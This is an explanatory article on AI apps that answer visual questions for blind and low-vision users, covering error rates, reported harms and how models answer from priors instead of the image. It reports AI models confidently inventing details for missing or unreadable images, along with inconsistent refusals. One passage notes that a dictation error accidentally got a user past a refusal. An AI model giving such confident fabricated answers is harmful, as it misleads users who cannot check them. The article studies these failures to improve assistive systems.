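# Assistive AI that answers visual questions for blind and low-vision users: explanations, reliability and grounding in the image

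## What assistive visual question answering is, and why its users cannot check the answers

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Blind people and people with low vision (partial sight that ordinary glasses do not correct) use phone apps and camera glasses for this every day. They photograph something, ask about it and act on the spoken reply. Here, an assistive system is any product or prototype that they use this way.

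A blind man might find a box of painkillers with no braille on it at the back of a drawer, open an app and photograph the box. The app describes the photo in one sentence, as a small medicine box on a wooden table. He asks aloud what strength the tablets are. The phone converts his speech to text and sends the question, with the photo, to an AI model on a remote server. A few seconds later, a synthetic voice tells him that each tablet is 200 milligrams, and he takes two.

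The scene is invented, but it follows the steps of a real app. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Among other mistakes, the app got medicine doses wrong, with errors such as 100 mg for 200 mg, which sound much alike.

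### From photo to sentence

Current assistive systems run on vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and write text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. In a common design, the encoder cuts the photo into small squares, for instance 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then updates each list using all the others, so that the numbers for one corner of a printed "2" also contain some information about the digits beside it. The connecting mechanism converts these lists into "visual tokens", which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The user's question follows in that format, so the language model processes the photo and the question as a single sequence. The output is only text, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B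 Technical Report* (2026) explains for one such model.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every token in its vocabulary is as the next one, selects one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. For a photo $I$, a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$p(a \mid I, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, I, q)$$

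Every factor on the right depends on the photo, the question and the words already written. *DEX-AR* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining the output of such models, lists the same three influences. The formula does not specify how much each influence must contribute.

The painkiller answer shows why that matters. A model could write "Each tablet is" from the question alone, with no photo, and "milligrams" is close to certain once a number stands before it. Only the number really depends on the photo, and even that can be partly predicted without it. If the drug is often sold in 200 mg tablets, "200" will be fairly probable before the model uses the photo. This is a prior, the probability a model gives an answer based on its training data before it uses the image. A standard example is a colour prior, such as a high probability that a banana is yellow. If glare hides the digits on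 the box, the prior alone may determine the number.

An answer is grounded when it depends on the relevant evidence in the image and would change if that evidence changed. If the box in front of the camera were labelled 400 mg instead of 200 mg, a grounded answer would change to "400". But a user can't hear the difference between a grounded "200" and a guessed "200", because the synthetic voice reads them identically. Hearing the probabilities wouldn't be enough to distinguish them either, since a strong prior can make a word very probable with little help from the photo.

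For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image and sent them without one to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. These details included number plates and expiry dates, and the wording gave no hint that an image was missing. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) reported rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models that lacked relevant visual evidence.

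These figures are not error rates for ordinary photos, and newer models have since replaced those that Asadi and colleagues tested. Still, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) describes the behaviour as frequent. For example, a user's photo might fail to upload, and the user would hear an expiry date anyway.

A hallucination is a statement about an image that nothing in the image supports. Asadi and colleagues use a separate term, mirage, for a description of an image that nobody supplied. Both sound like ordinary sentences, so the listener cannot recognize them from the wording alone.

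### From crowd workers to camera glasses

In the first widely known service of this kind, people answered the questions. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) described an iPhone app that let a blind user take a photo, speak a question and hear replies from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Eleven blind people tried it for a week and asked 82 questions. The first reply took a little over two minutes on average, and each question received about three replies for a total of seven cents.

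One VizWiz participant photographed an oven and asked what temperature it was set to. The first worker thought 425 degrees but added that the image was difficult to see, the second wrote 400 and the third 450. Anyone who heard all three replies knew that the temperature was still uncertain. VizWiz provided this warning more or less by accident, and an app that gives only one answer loses it.

The workers could also say that they did not know. One, asked about the colour of a pillow, replied that they couldn't tell. Declining to answer because the evidence is too weak is called abstention. Bigham and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it accurately described what was wrong with a photo. This was reasonable, since only 55 of the 82 questions could be answered from the photos. Seventeen photos were too blurry and nine were too dark.

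After the app's public release in 2011, about 11,000 people asked it more than 72,000 questions over four years. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned part of that record into a research dataset of 31,173 questions, each with its photo and ten newly collected answers. Earlier datasets relied on questions that crowd workers, research staff or computer programs made up, mostly about clean pictures from existing collections. In VizWiz, the person asking had taken the picture and could not see it. Some photos had a finger over the lens, and some recordings of the spoken questions started in the middle of a sentence.

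For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were that the photo was unsuitable or the question unanswerable. A question is unanswerable if the photo does not contain enough information to answer it. The best models of the day, when trained on the standard dataset, scored about 0.14 on an accuracy measure where people scored 0.75. Retraining them on VizWiz raised this only to about 0.47.

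The dataset has a gap relevant to the painkiller box. To protect privacy, Gurari and colleagues removed faces, addressed mail, financial statements and prescriptions. That was surely right, but it means that a good score on VizWiz is little evidence that a system can read prescription labels, where a wrong answer could do great harm. The published examples do include a question about pills, but the photo was too poor for anyone to answer it.

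Commercial apps developed alongside this research. Microsoft's Seeing AI identified objects and read text automatically, while Be My Eyes connected blind people with sighted volunteers by live video and Aira did the same with trained staff. Be My Eyes and OpenAI later introduced Be My AI, in which GPT-4 answers instead of a volunteer. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, interviewed 14 people who had used Be My AI for at least two months and found that they asked it for recipe ideas and outfit advice as well as help with their mail. Seeing AI and another app, Envision, have also adopted vision-language models.

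The new apps hold conversations, which the original VizWiz did not. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 418 exchanges between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The typical exchange ran to three turns and the longest to 21. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as what people typed or said. Some of that length is useful detail, but the listener has to take all of it on trust.

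With camera glasses, users don't have to hold a phone. Arora (2026) reports in *Meta AI glasses can now help blind users see the world* that wearers of Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses can set a button to describe their surroundings, or start a Be My Eyes video call with a friend by voice. Another recent option, Google's Guided Vision, describes the view from an Android phone's camera (Digital Matters, *Guided Vision in Gemini Live*, 2026).

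### Who asks, and about what

Many users of these systems have some sight. Of the 20 people in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 13 identified as blind and seven as having low vision. Some had lost peripheral vision and some central vision, and three reported colour blindness. Seven of the 11 participants in *Say It My Way* were legally blind, a category that includes people with usable sight. MadameNoire's *How Meta AI Glasses Are Helping This Legally Blind Black Woman* profiles Chrichelle Brown, who sees people and objects but not detail. When she asks her glasses what is in front of her, the description can include the design on someone's shirt.

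A user like Brown can catch some mistakes unaided. If the glasses describe a room as empty and she sees three people in it, she knows the description is wrong. She can't check a description of the design on the shirt that way. People mostly ask about what they cannot make out, so partial sight probably helps least in checking the answers they ask for.

In the 2010 trial the largest group of questions, 22 of 82, concerned colour. Another 14 were open requests such as "What is this?", 13 asked what kind of thing something was, and 12 asked for text. A further 12 asked whether a particular object was in the picture. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues sorted 549 answerable questions from late 2024 and found a different order:

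| What the user wanted | Questions |
|---|---|
| Text or graphics read out | 156 |
| An object identified | 121 |
| Something confirmed | 104 |
| A visual feature, such as colour | 86 |
| A general description | 61 |
| The location of something | 21 |

The 2024 app described each photo before anyone asked a question, so it had often covered the obvious points already, and the two teams sorted their questions differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show that blind people have lost interest in colour. Location may also be more important than one would infer from 21 questions. Bigham and colleagues noticed that someone facing a shelf of soup cans would ask about one can after another until the answer was tomato, using questions about identity to find something.

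About two thirds of the 2024 entries came from participants' own homes or those of friends and family. Participants wanted to know whether pomegranates looked ripe and whether a sausage was cooked. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, used the app to monitor her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill.

### Hearing a wrong answer

If a system says a blue mug is red, a sighted user can see the mistake, but a blind user is left believing the mug is red. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) calls this a verification asymmetry. Blind users also cannot inspect the photo they send, whereas a sighted user would notice glare on a medicine box and take another picture.

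Users may discover a mistake only through what happens afterwards, if at all. One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app answered no, but a friend who happened to be nearby said yes. Another participant learned that the app had misread his seat number when there was confusion as he boarded a plane. A third challenged the app's statement that his printer had braille markings, which can be checked by touch. But a 100 mg tablet and a 200 mg one may feel and smell the same, and a single wrong dose may have no effect that anyone would trace back to an app.

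Sighted users can check more answers than blind users can, but not all of them. Many sighted people photograph a mushroom because they do not know what it is, and they cannot check the answer by looking harder. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) documents the tactics blind users have worked out for themselves, and argues that most efforts to deal with AI errors have ignored blind users and so produced checks they cannot use.

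Users may not be able to check a system's explanations either. An explanation is an account of why the system gave its answer. For images, it is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that influenced the model, which is no use to someone who cannot see it. A system can instead give a spoken explanation, for example that it read "200 mg" at the lower edge of the label, but a vision-language model generates that sentence in the same way as it generated the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, but a listener may be unable to tell a faithful explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

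Users' inability to check the answers also distorts their feedback to researchers. Participants in the 2024 study rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76, although more than a fifth of the answers contained false information. Low ratings typically came from people who already had some idea of the right answer or found out soon afterwards. Mistakes that users didn't notice could not lower the ratings, so Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had to check the replies against the photos.

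## How often the answers are wrong in daily use, and what follows

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues checked the AI's replies from every conversation in their two-week diary study. They collected the data between October and December 2024 with an app they built themselves, because commercial apps give researchers no way to collect usage data. They modelled the app on Seeing AI and ran it on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

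After each photo, the app gave a one-sentence description. Participants could ask follow-up questions, and the app sent the model the photo and the conversation so far with each one. The researchers had prompted the model to give a short description that left out anything obvious to a blind person. The prompt did not mention follow-up questions, so the model had no instruction to express uncertainty.

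The participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers first decided which questions the photos could settle. Whether a cat is awake counts as answerable if its eyes are visible, for instance, but what the cat is feeling does not. That left 549 questions:

| What the app did | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 311 |
| Answered partly correctly (incomplete, but nothing false) | 35 |
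| Answered partly incorrectly (true and false mixed) | 43 |
| Answered incorrectly | 79 |
| Declined to answer | 59 |
| Ignored the question | 4 |
| Failed for technical reasons | 18 |

The app answered 56.6% of the questions correctly and gave false information in reply to 22.2%. The second figure slightly understates how often its answers were wrong, because the total includes 81 questions that it never answered. Users act on the answers they get, and 122 of those 468 answers (26%) contained something false.

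The app did worst at reading text. It gave false information in reply to 54 of 156 text questions (34.6%) and declined another 28. Again counting only the answers it gave, 54 of 118 (46%) contained something false. The mistakes were mostly small, such as a wrong cooking time, number of servings or address, or confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. The app also did badly on questions about where things were, with errors in about a third of its replies, though there were only 21 such questions. It did better at identifying objects (57.9% correct), confirming something the user already suspected (68.3%) and describing visual features such as colour (77.1%).

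Few of the 59 refusals had much to do with weak evidence. When the app declined to read text, it was mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. It refused to read one participant's envelope but read another's letter aloud, including salary details. A third participant accidentally got around a refusal when a typing or dictation error turned a request to describe a man into "Discord a man there". When text was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident answer anyway.

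### Why good descriptions can mislead

The opening descriptions were far more accurate than the answers. Of the 550 descriptions the researchers scored, 505 (91.8%) contained nothing false, 41 contained one error and four contained two or more. In the group's earlier diary study, which used a Microsoft captioning model, only 101 of 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said.

But the scores for descriptions and answers measure different things. A description got full marks if it contained nothing false, however much it left out, and the model selected what to mention. For example, it could get full marks for describing a painkiller box as a small medicine box on a table, without mentioning the strength of the tablets. In follow-up questions, participants chose the topic, and they typically asked about details that did not stand out or wanted a label read word for word.

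Users can also check many descriptions without seeing. Someone who photographs a mug usually knows it is a mug, so each correct description gives them a little evidence that the app works. Follow-up questions are about things the user doesn't know, so wrong answers often go unnoticed. Users therefore come to trust the app mainly through its descriptions, which are the easier task. One participant said she gradually stopped cross-checking the app as its answers kept turning out to be accurate.

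The trust ratings fit this account. They averaged 3.76 out of 5, and of 446 rated entries, 270 received one of the two highest scores and only 26 received one of the two lowest. But participants rated each entry as a whole, so the ratings don't separate trust in the description from trust in the answers. It is reasonable to infer that trust carried over from one to the other, but nobody has shown this directly.

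Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that the gap in accuracy comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to favour highly rated ones. If raters dislike "I'm not sure", the model learns to guess. This may well be part of the reason, but the study did not test it. A simpler explanation is that answering the questions was harder than describing the images.

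The study has other limits. All 20 participants had used such apps before, and they knew that researchers would see their photos. They had also agreed not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so they may have taken fewer risks than usual. One person contributed 62 entries and another only five.

### Thirteen open models on harder material

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 open models, which anyone can download, on tasks chosen with users' help. The team, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, first surveyed 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it, 9% would not and 4% were unsure. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and many said they struggled to tell whether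 the information was right. Some mentioned apps that mistook shadows for obstacles.

The researchers then set up five kinds of task. Not every model could attempt every task. The scores below are all out of 100, but they come from several measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|
| Describing photos | 70.9–81.0 in general; 47.4–76.9 where a good description needs cultural knowledge |
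| Answering questions about photos | 40.2–75.6 in English; 16.9–44.9 in other languages |
| Transcribing braille from an image | 2.0–9.9 for seven models; 73.8 for the eighth |
| Naming objects in videos | 52.2–69.8 for everyday objects; 20.8–44.2 for assistive ones |
| Answering questions about videos | 56.0–78.2 on appearance; 46.3–64.1 on position; 7.7–17.7 on things not shown |

The photos and questions in the first two rows come from VizWiz. A model called PaliGemma had the best English score, 75.6, but this is less impressive than it looks because its training data included VizWiz questions and its score fell to 16.9 in other languages. The researchers also found signs of memorization when they read two other models' answers. One human answer in the dataset mistakenly gives "blanket" for a picture of a blank CD, and both models gave the same wrong answer in several languages.

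The low scores for assistive objects are a problem for a technology meant for blind people. One model tended to call braille readers and audiobook players "remote control" or something similar. Poor braille transcription seems fixable with extra training, which raised Llama 3.2's score from 8.5 to as much as 86.4. Most of the improvement came within the first 30,000 examples.

The worst results came from questions about things that the video did not show. The researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 videos filmed by blind and low-vision people, and made some of the questions unanswerable. One was about what was written on a parcel. The video didn't contain enough information to tell, but a model answered "Amazon" instead of pointing that out. LLaVA-Video had the highest score on questions about appearance (78.2) and the lowest on unanswerable questions (7.7). A model's accuracy on ordinary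 questions can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles unanswerable ones.

In the diary study, 77 of the 626 questions users asked, about one in eight, could not be answered from the photo. Users often cannot know this beforehand, since the label they need may be on the other side of the box.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, quotes one of the researchers, Anders Søgaard, as saying that the most difficult questions get the most confident answers. This is better taken as an expert's observation than as a measured finding, because the main results measure accuracy, not confidence. The models were fairly small, with at most 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and their scores can't be assumed to hold for commercial apps, which run on other models.

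### What is known about newer models

No one appears to have published an error rate for a model released in 2026 on blind people's own photos and questions. The research lags well behind the products. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, for example, came out in March 2026 but tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper also shows how much an error rate depends on the scoring. In one test, Claude's directions were to walk straight ahead to a chair "directly in front of you", although a table stood in the way. The answer still counted as correct on both route and obstacles, because it gave a route and included no made-up obstacles.

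The closest thing to a current test is *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 761 videos published in July, though the newest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Visually impaired people recorded or shared 530 of the videos, and trained staff filmed the rest in imitation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better than open models at rejecting questions that did not match the video. Models in general had the most trouble warning the user about a hazard in time without being asked.

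Only general vision tests exist for the models of 2026. One of them, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but despite its name it does not use blind people's photos. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 across the broad categories but still failed many of the items. So error rates in assistive use have probably fallen since 2024, but nobody knows by how much.

A lower error rate doesn't reduce the danger in proportion if users check less as the system improves. What matters most is the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed. If $e$ is the share of wrong answers and $d$ the share of those that the user detects, it is

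$$u = e(1 - d)$$

Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong and users notice half of the errors. Then 10% of all answers mislead them. If a better model gets only 5% wrong but users have stopped checking and notice none of the errors, 5% still mislead them. The error rate has fallen by three quarters, but the rate of undetected errors has fallen only by half. These numbers are made up, but a detection rate of one half is plausible. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) reports that blind participants who were looking for errors caught only half of them, and did not do significantly better on a second attempt.

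### How many users report harm

Many wrong answers do no harm. In a 2025 survey, the American Foundation for the Blind, a US nonprofit, asked 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans who use AI whether a wrong answer had harmed them. Nineteen disability organizations helped to shape the questions. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of the disabled participants had used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of the nondisabled participants.

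A follow-up analysis by Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, covers the 622 participants who used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision. In that group, 51% used such descriptions at least once a day, 93% used them to read text, and 76% used them for details such as what is in a can. Reading text was the task with the most errors in the diary study.

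Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said that a mistake by the AI had hurt them. About 9% of sighted people with other disabilities said the same, as did about 9% of nondisabled people. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the rates differ because blind users can't confirm a description by looking and more often rely on one for medical or financial information. Frequency of use could also contribute. Only 9% of sighted users consulted these descriptions daily, so they had fewer chances to encounter a harmful mistake.

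The 21% is a share of people, not of answers, so it includes anyone who had suffered even one harmful mistake in years of use. But it includes only mistakes that people noticed and connected with the harm, so someone who had unknowingly taken the wrong dose would have answered no. The survey also covered only people who use AI, so it may have missed some who gave up on it after a bad experience.

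Users' own estimates of accuracy are consistent with this. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call the descriptions mostly accurate (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of automatic captions for speech. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* takes this pattern as a sign that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. That makes sense, because 473 of the 527 disabled caption users could hear, and so could compare the captions with the speech, while most of the disabled people who used descriptions were blind or had low vision. But blind users may in fact get more accurate descriptions, because they take more care over their photos or choose better apps.

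The survey also collected individual cases. One participant used an AI tool to fill in tax forms that did not work with a screen reader (software that reads a computer's screen aloud). The tool gave wrong information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the participant checked it with a person first. Another asked an AI for the directions on a tube of skin medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". A third used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a test they had to take for a job. The descriptions kept changing, and the participant thinks this may be why they did not get the job.

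### Which harms matter most

An error is more dangerous if the user doesn't find out in time or if the consequences can't be undone. The table sorts the cases from the survey and the diary study by these two factors. For errors that somebody caught, the columns show what would probably have happened otherwise.

| When the user finds out | Can mostly be undone | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
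| In time | Wrong information for a tax form | Directions to chew tablets, for a skin medication; mouldy cheese described as free of mould |
| Too late | A wrong seat number on a plane | Changing descriptions of pictures in a job test |
| Perhaps never | A wrong number of servings on a food packet | A medicine dose misread as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, or the reverse |

The errors in the top row did little harm, but mostly because of luck or effort outside the app. In the cheese case, a friend happened to be nearby. The tax filer asked someone. The user who was told to chew tablets had a tube of cream, so they could reject the instruction without help. If the AI had read "apply twice a day" as "apply four times a day", the same person would have had no reason to doubt it.

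Small mistakes can therefore be more dangerous than alarming ones. Users can tell when an answer is wildly wrong, but one that is off by a single digit sounds just like a correct answer. Better models may well eliminate the absurd mistakes first, since developers also notice these most easily. The remaining errors would then be fewer but harder to catch, and users would have less experience of the app being wrong.

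Finding out too late is often just annoying, as it was for the passenger with the wrong seat number, who gave the app the lowest satisfaction score. Social mistakes can be impossible to undo even when the user discovers them quickly. *Misfitting With AI* mentions that blind people worry about mislabelled bathroom signs, where they would learn of the error almost at once, but only after walking in.

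The bottom right corner of the table deserves the most attention but has the least evidence. The diary study documents misread doses but no resulting injuries. That would be expected whether such injuries are rare or just go unrecognized, so it offers little reassurance. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by checking the answers to medication questions against the photos and then asking users what they did next.

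### Compared with having no answer

These systems can still be useful to blind people despite their errors. Eight of the 20 diary participants used the app to find out what was on a computer screen when their screen reader had failed. One participant photographed labelled and unlabelled boxes while preparing to move house, then asked where a particular delivery was. Another asked about the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to make sense of the layout, and he said access to this kind of information could be "really life-changing".

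Older technology was often not an adequate substitute. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads text aloud, got every word right on flat printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Asking a sighted person works better for many things, when one is available, but it means showing them the bank statement or doctor's letter. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of the people who used visual descriptions preferred an AI to a human for reading sensitive papers, as long as the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of the disabled users still preferred the AI.

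Often the realistic alternative is no information at all. Whether an unreliable answer is better than that depends on the stakes. Let $G$ be what a user gains from acting on a correct answer, $L$ what the user loses by acting on a false one, both compared with having no answer, and $p$ the probability that the answer is false. Acting on it without any check is worthwhile on average if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{L}{G} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

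In the diary study, 26% of answers were false overall, which makes the right-hand side about 2.8. A user benefits on balance if a false answer does less than 2.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For text, where 46% of answers were false, the limit is only about 1.2. These are rough estimates, because they count partly incorrect answers as false and incomplete ones as correct.

By this measure, even the 2024 app was worth using for many things. Getting the colour of a shirt wrong does little harm, and a passenger who is given the wrong seat number can ask the crew. Reading a medicine label is different, because an overdose can do far more harm than a correct reading does good. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, acting on the answer alone would make sense only if the error rate were below 1%.

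Having no answer also has an advantage, which is included in $L$ but not shown separately. A person who knows they can't read a label may ring a pharmacist or wait for a visitor, but a confident wrong answer removes the reason to do so. The survey participant with the skin medication has gone back to asking people and intends to confirm anything of that kind with a human. For medicine that is probably wise, but it gives up some of the independence and privacy that made the app attractive.

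## How a model answers from expectation instead of the image: colour and other priors

Some wrong answers are plain misreadings. Others follow a pattern: the system gives the answer that would usually be right, such as "yellow" for a banana that happens to be green. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with new evidence, shows when this happens. For a photo $I$, a question $q$ and a possible answer $a$:

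$$p(a \mid I, q) \propto p(a \mid q)\; p(I \mid a, q)$$

The first factor on the right is the prior. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable such a photo would be if the answer were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two factors for each possible answer, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

### A green banana in bad light

Suppose someone photographs a green banana in a dim kitchen and asks what colour it is. For simplicity, assume only two possible answers, with priors of 0.9 for yellow and 0.1 for green. Even in this light, the photo is three times as probable if the banana is green as if it is yellow. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for yellow and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for green. Yellow's probability is therefore 0.9 out of 1.2, or 75%, so the model answers "yellow".

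With the lamp on, a green banana is 50 times as likely as a yellow one to produce this photo. The weights are now 0.1 × 50 = 5 for green and 0.9 for yellow, so the probability of green is about 85% and the user hears "green".

| Photo | How many times as probable if the banana is green | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour information | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Dim | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Break-even point | 9 | 50% | 50% |
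| Clear | 50 | 15% | 85% |

The answer changes at a ratio of 9 because the prior makes yellow nine times as probable as green. A stronger prior takes more evidence to overcome. If the prior for yellow were 0.99, the model would answer "yellow" even for the clear photo, with a probability of 66%.

The poorer the photo, the more the prior determines the answer. This matters for blind photographers because many of their photos in the first VizWiz trial were too blurry or too dark. The dim photo in the example lowered the probability of yellow from 90% to 75%, but it did not change the answer the user heard. A yellow banana in the same light would have got the same reply, so the answer was not grounded in the image. If the photo had held no colour information, the model would have been even more confident of "yellow", because the probability would have stayed at 90%.

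Some small vision-language models come fairly close to following Bayes' rule. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four open models an image and a written passage that supported different answers. In one example, the image showed a clear blue sky and the passage described a grey one. They blurred the image or replaced words in the passage at random, and recorded which answer each model preferred.

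To predict that preference, they added the evidence from the text and the evidence from the image to the model's preference when it had neither source. (On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition.) With one adjustable weight for text and another for images, the sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%, so the models seem to combine their sources instead of choosing one.

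The weights matter because a model can undervalue a good photo. If it gave the photo half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, a ratio of 50 would count as only about 7, and the model would answer "yellow" even with the clear picture of the banana.

Printed text is especially vulnerable to blur. With scanned documents, the mildest blur was enough to make one model, Qwen3.5-4B, switch from the answer in the image to the answer in the prompt's text passage. Barua and colleagues think this is because the answers depend on fine detail, which even slight blur destroys. However, these experiments mainly tested images against text in the prompt, so they are better evidence that models add up evidence than that models have strong colour priors.

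*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that blur removes small text and fine edges from a photo but largely preserves the layout and coarse shapes. A model may therefore still recognize a medicine box, and expect its usual dose, when it can no longer read the number.

Models often keep answering when an image is too blurred to read. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three small models that answered questions about increasingly blurred images. Many of their answers stayed the same through all seven levels of blur, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and the models did not consistently report that the image was unreadable.

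Removing the colour from a photo has a similar effect. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) converted photos of 708 kinds of object to greyscale and asked several models what colour the object was. The expected answer was "gray", and all the models did poorly. Colour priors could explain this, but so could a general preference for certain words. Even "gray" would not help a blind user much. A useful reply would say that the photo has no colour, but the researchers asked for a single word. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) examines the related problem of models naming colours for uncoloured or partly coloured drawings.

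### How researchers discovered the problem

Earlier models also relied on priors. In early datasets for visual question answering, the answer could often be guessed from the question alone. Many questions that began "What sport is" had the answer "tennis", so a system could score well by learning the most common answer to each type of question. The opening words were a spurious cue, a feature that often occurs with the right answer but does not determine it.

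Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, tried to fix this with VQA v2, a dataset of paired similar images for which the same question has different answers. A system that ignores the image can get at most one of each pair right. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the existing data into VQA-CP, where the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A system that has merely learned to answer "tennis" therefore does badly. Systems that had scored well on the original datasets did much worse on VQA-CP.

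Models can sometimes answer ordinary test questions without the picture. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the images in one test with random noise. Eight models still averaged more than 95% correct on multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. If camels in photos are nearly always in deserts, a model can answer a question about a camel's surroundings from the word "camel".

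Researchers therefore turned to counterfactual images, which they edit or generate so that the true answer differs from the expected one. For example, if a model calls a blue strawberry red, it is probably relying on its prior that strawberries are red.

### Recoloured objects: mostly correct answers

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset of this kind called Visual CounterFact. They chose objects with a well-known colour, found a photo of each on a white background and changed the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. The dataset contains 575 recoloured objects and a separate set of images in which the relative sizes of objects are wrong. They asked three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers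 about colour.

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", changed colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", changed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

When the question was about "this" object, changing its colour lowered the models' accuracy by at most about four percentage points, and the remaining errors were typically confusions between neighbouring shades such as gold and orange. The models had far more trouble ignoring the picture. When asked what colour most strawberries are while shown a blue one, they often answered "blue", which is close to the opposite of the banana problem.

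The usual colour still appeared in the models' intermediate results. A vision-language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Golovanevsky and colleagues converted the result after each layer into words. For "most" questions about recoloured objects, the probability of the usual colour tended to rise in the middle and later layers, before the visible colour became more probable near the end. For "this" questions, the visible colour was already more probable by the middle layers, but the probability of the usual colour still rose slightly in later layers.

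In June 2026, a partly overlapping team tested which components cause this, using recoloured objects from the same dataset and five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*). When asked for the colour of the object "here", all five models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour the object "usually" is, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time if the picture showed it in another colour.

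The researchers then switched off selected attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the input to another. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads strongly influenced the choice between the two colours. Switching off the heads that promoted the usual colour changed 68% to 96% of the answers to "usually" questions from the usual colour to the visible one. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to questions about the visible colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report the image by default and need an extra step to answer from memory.

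This is good news for users, but the team analysed only images for which a model had answered both questions correctly. That makes sense for studying how a model switches between the two sources, although it excludes every case in which a model called a blue strawberry red when asked about the one in the picture. The pictures were also very clear, each showing a single object in a strong colour on a white background. Bayes' rule predicts that the image will usually determine the answer under those conditions.

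### Extra legs and strange scenes: mostly wrong answers

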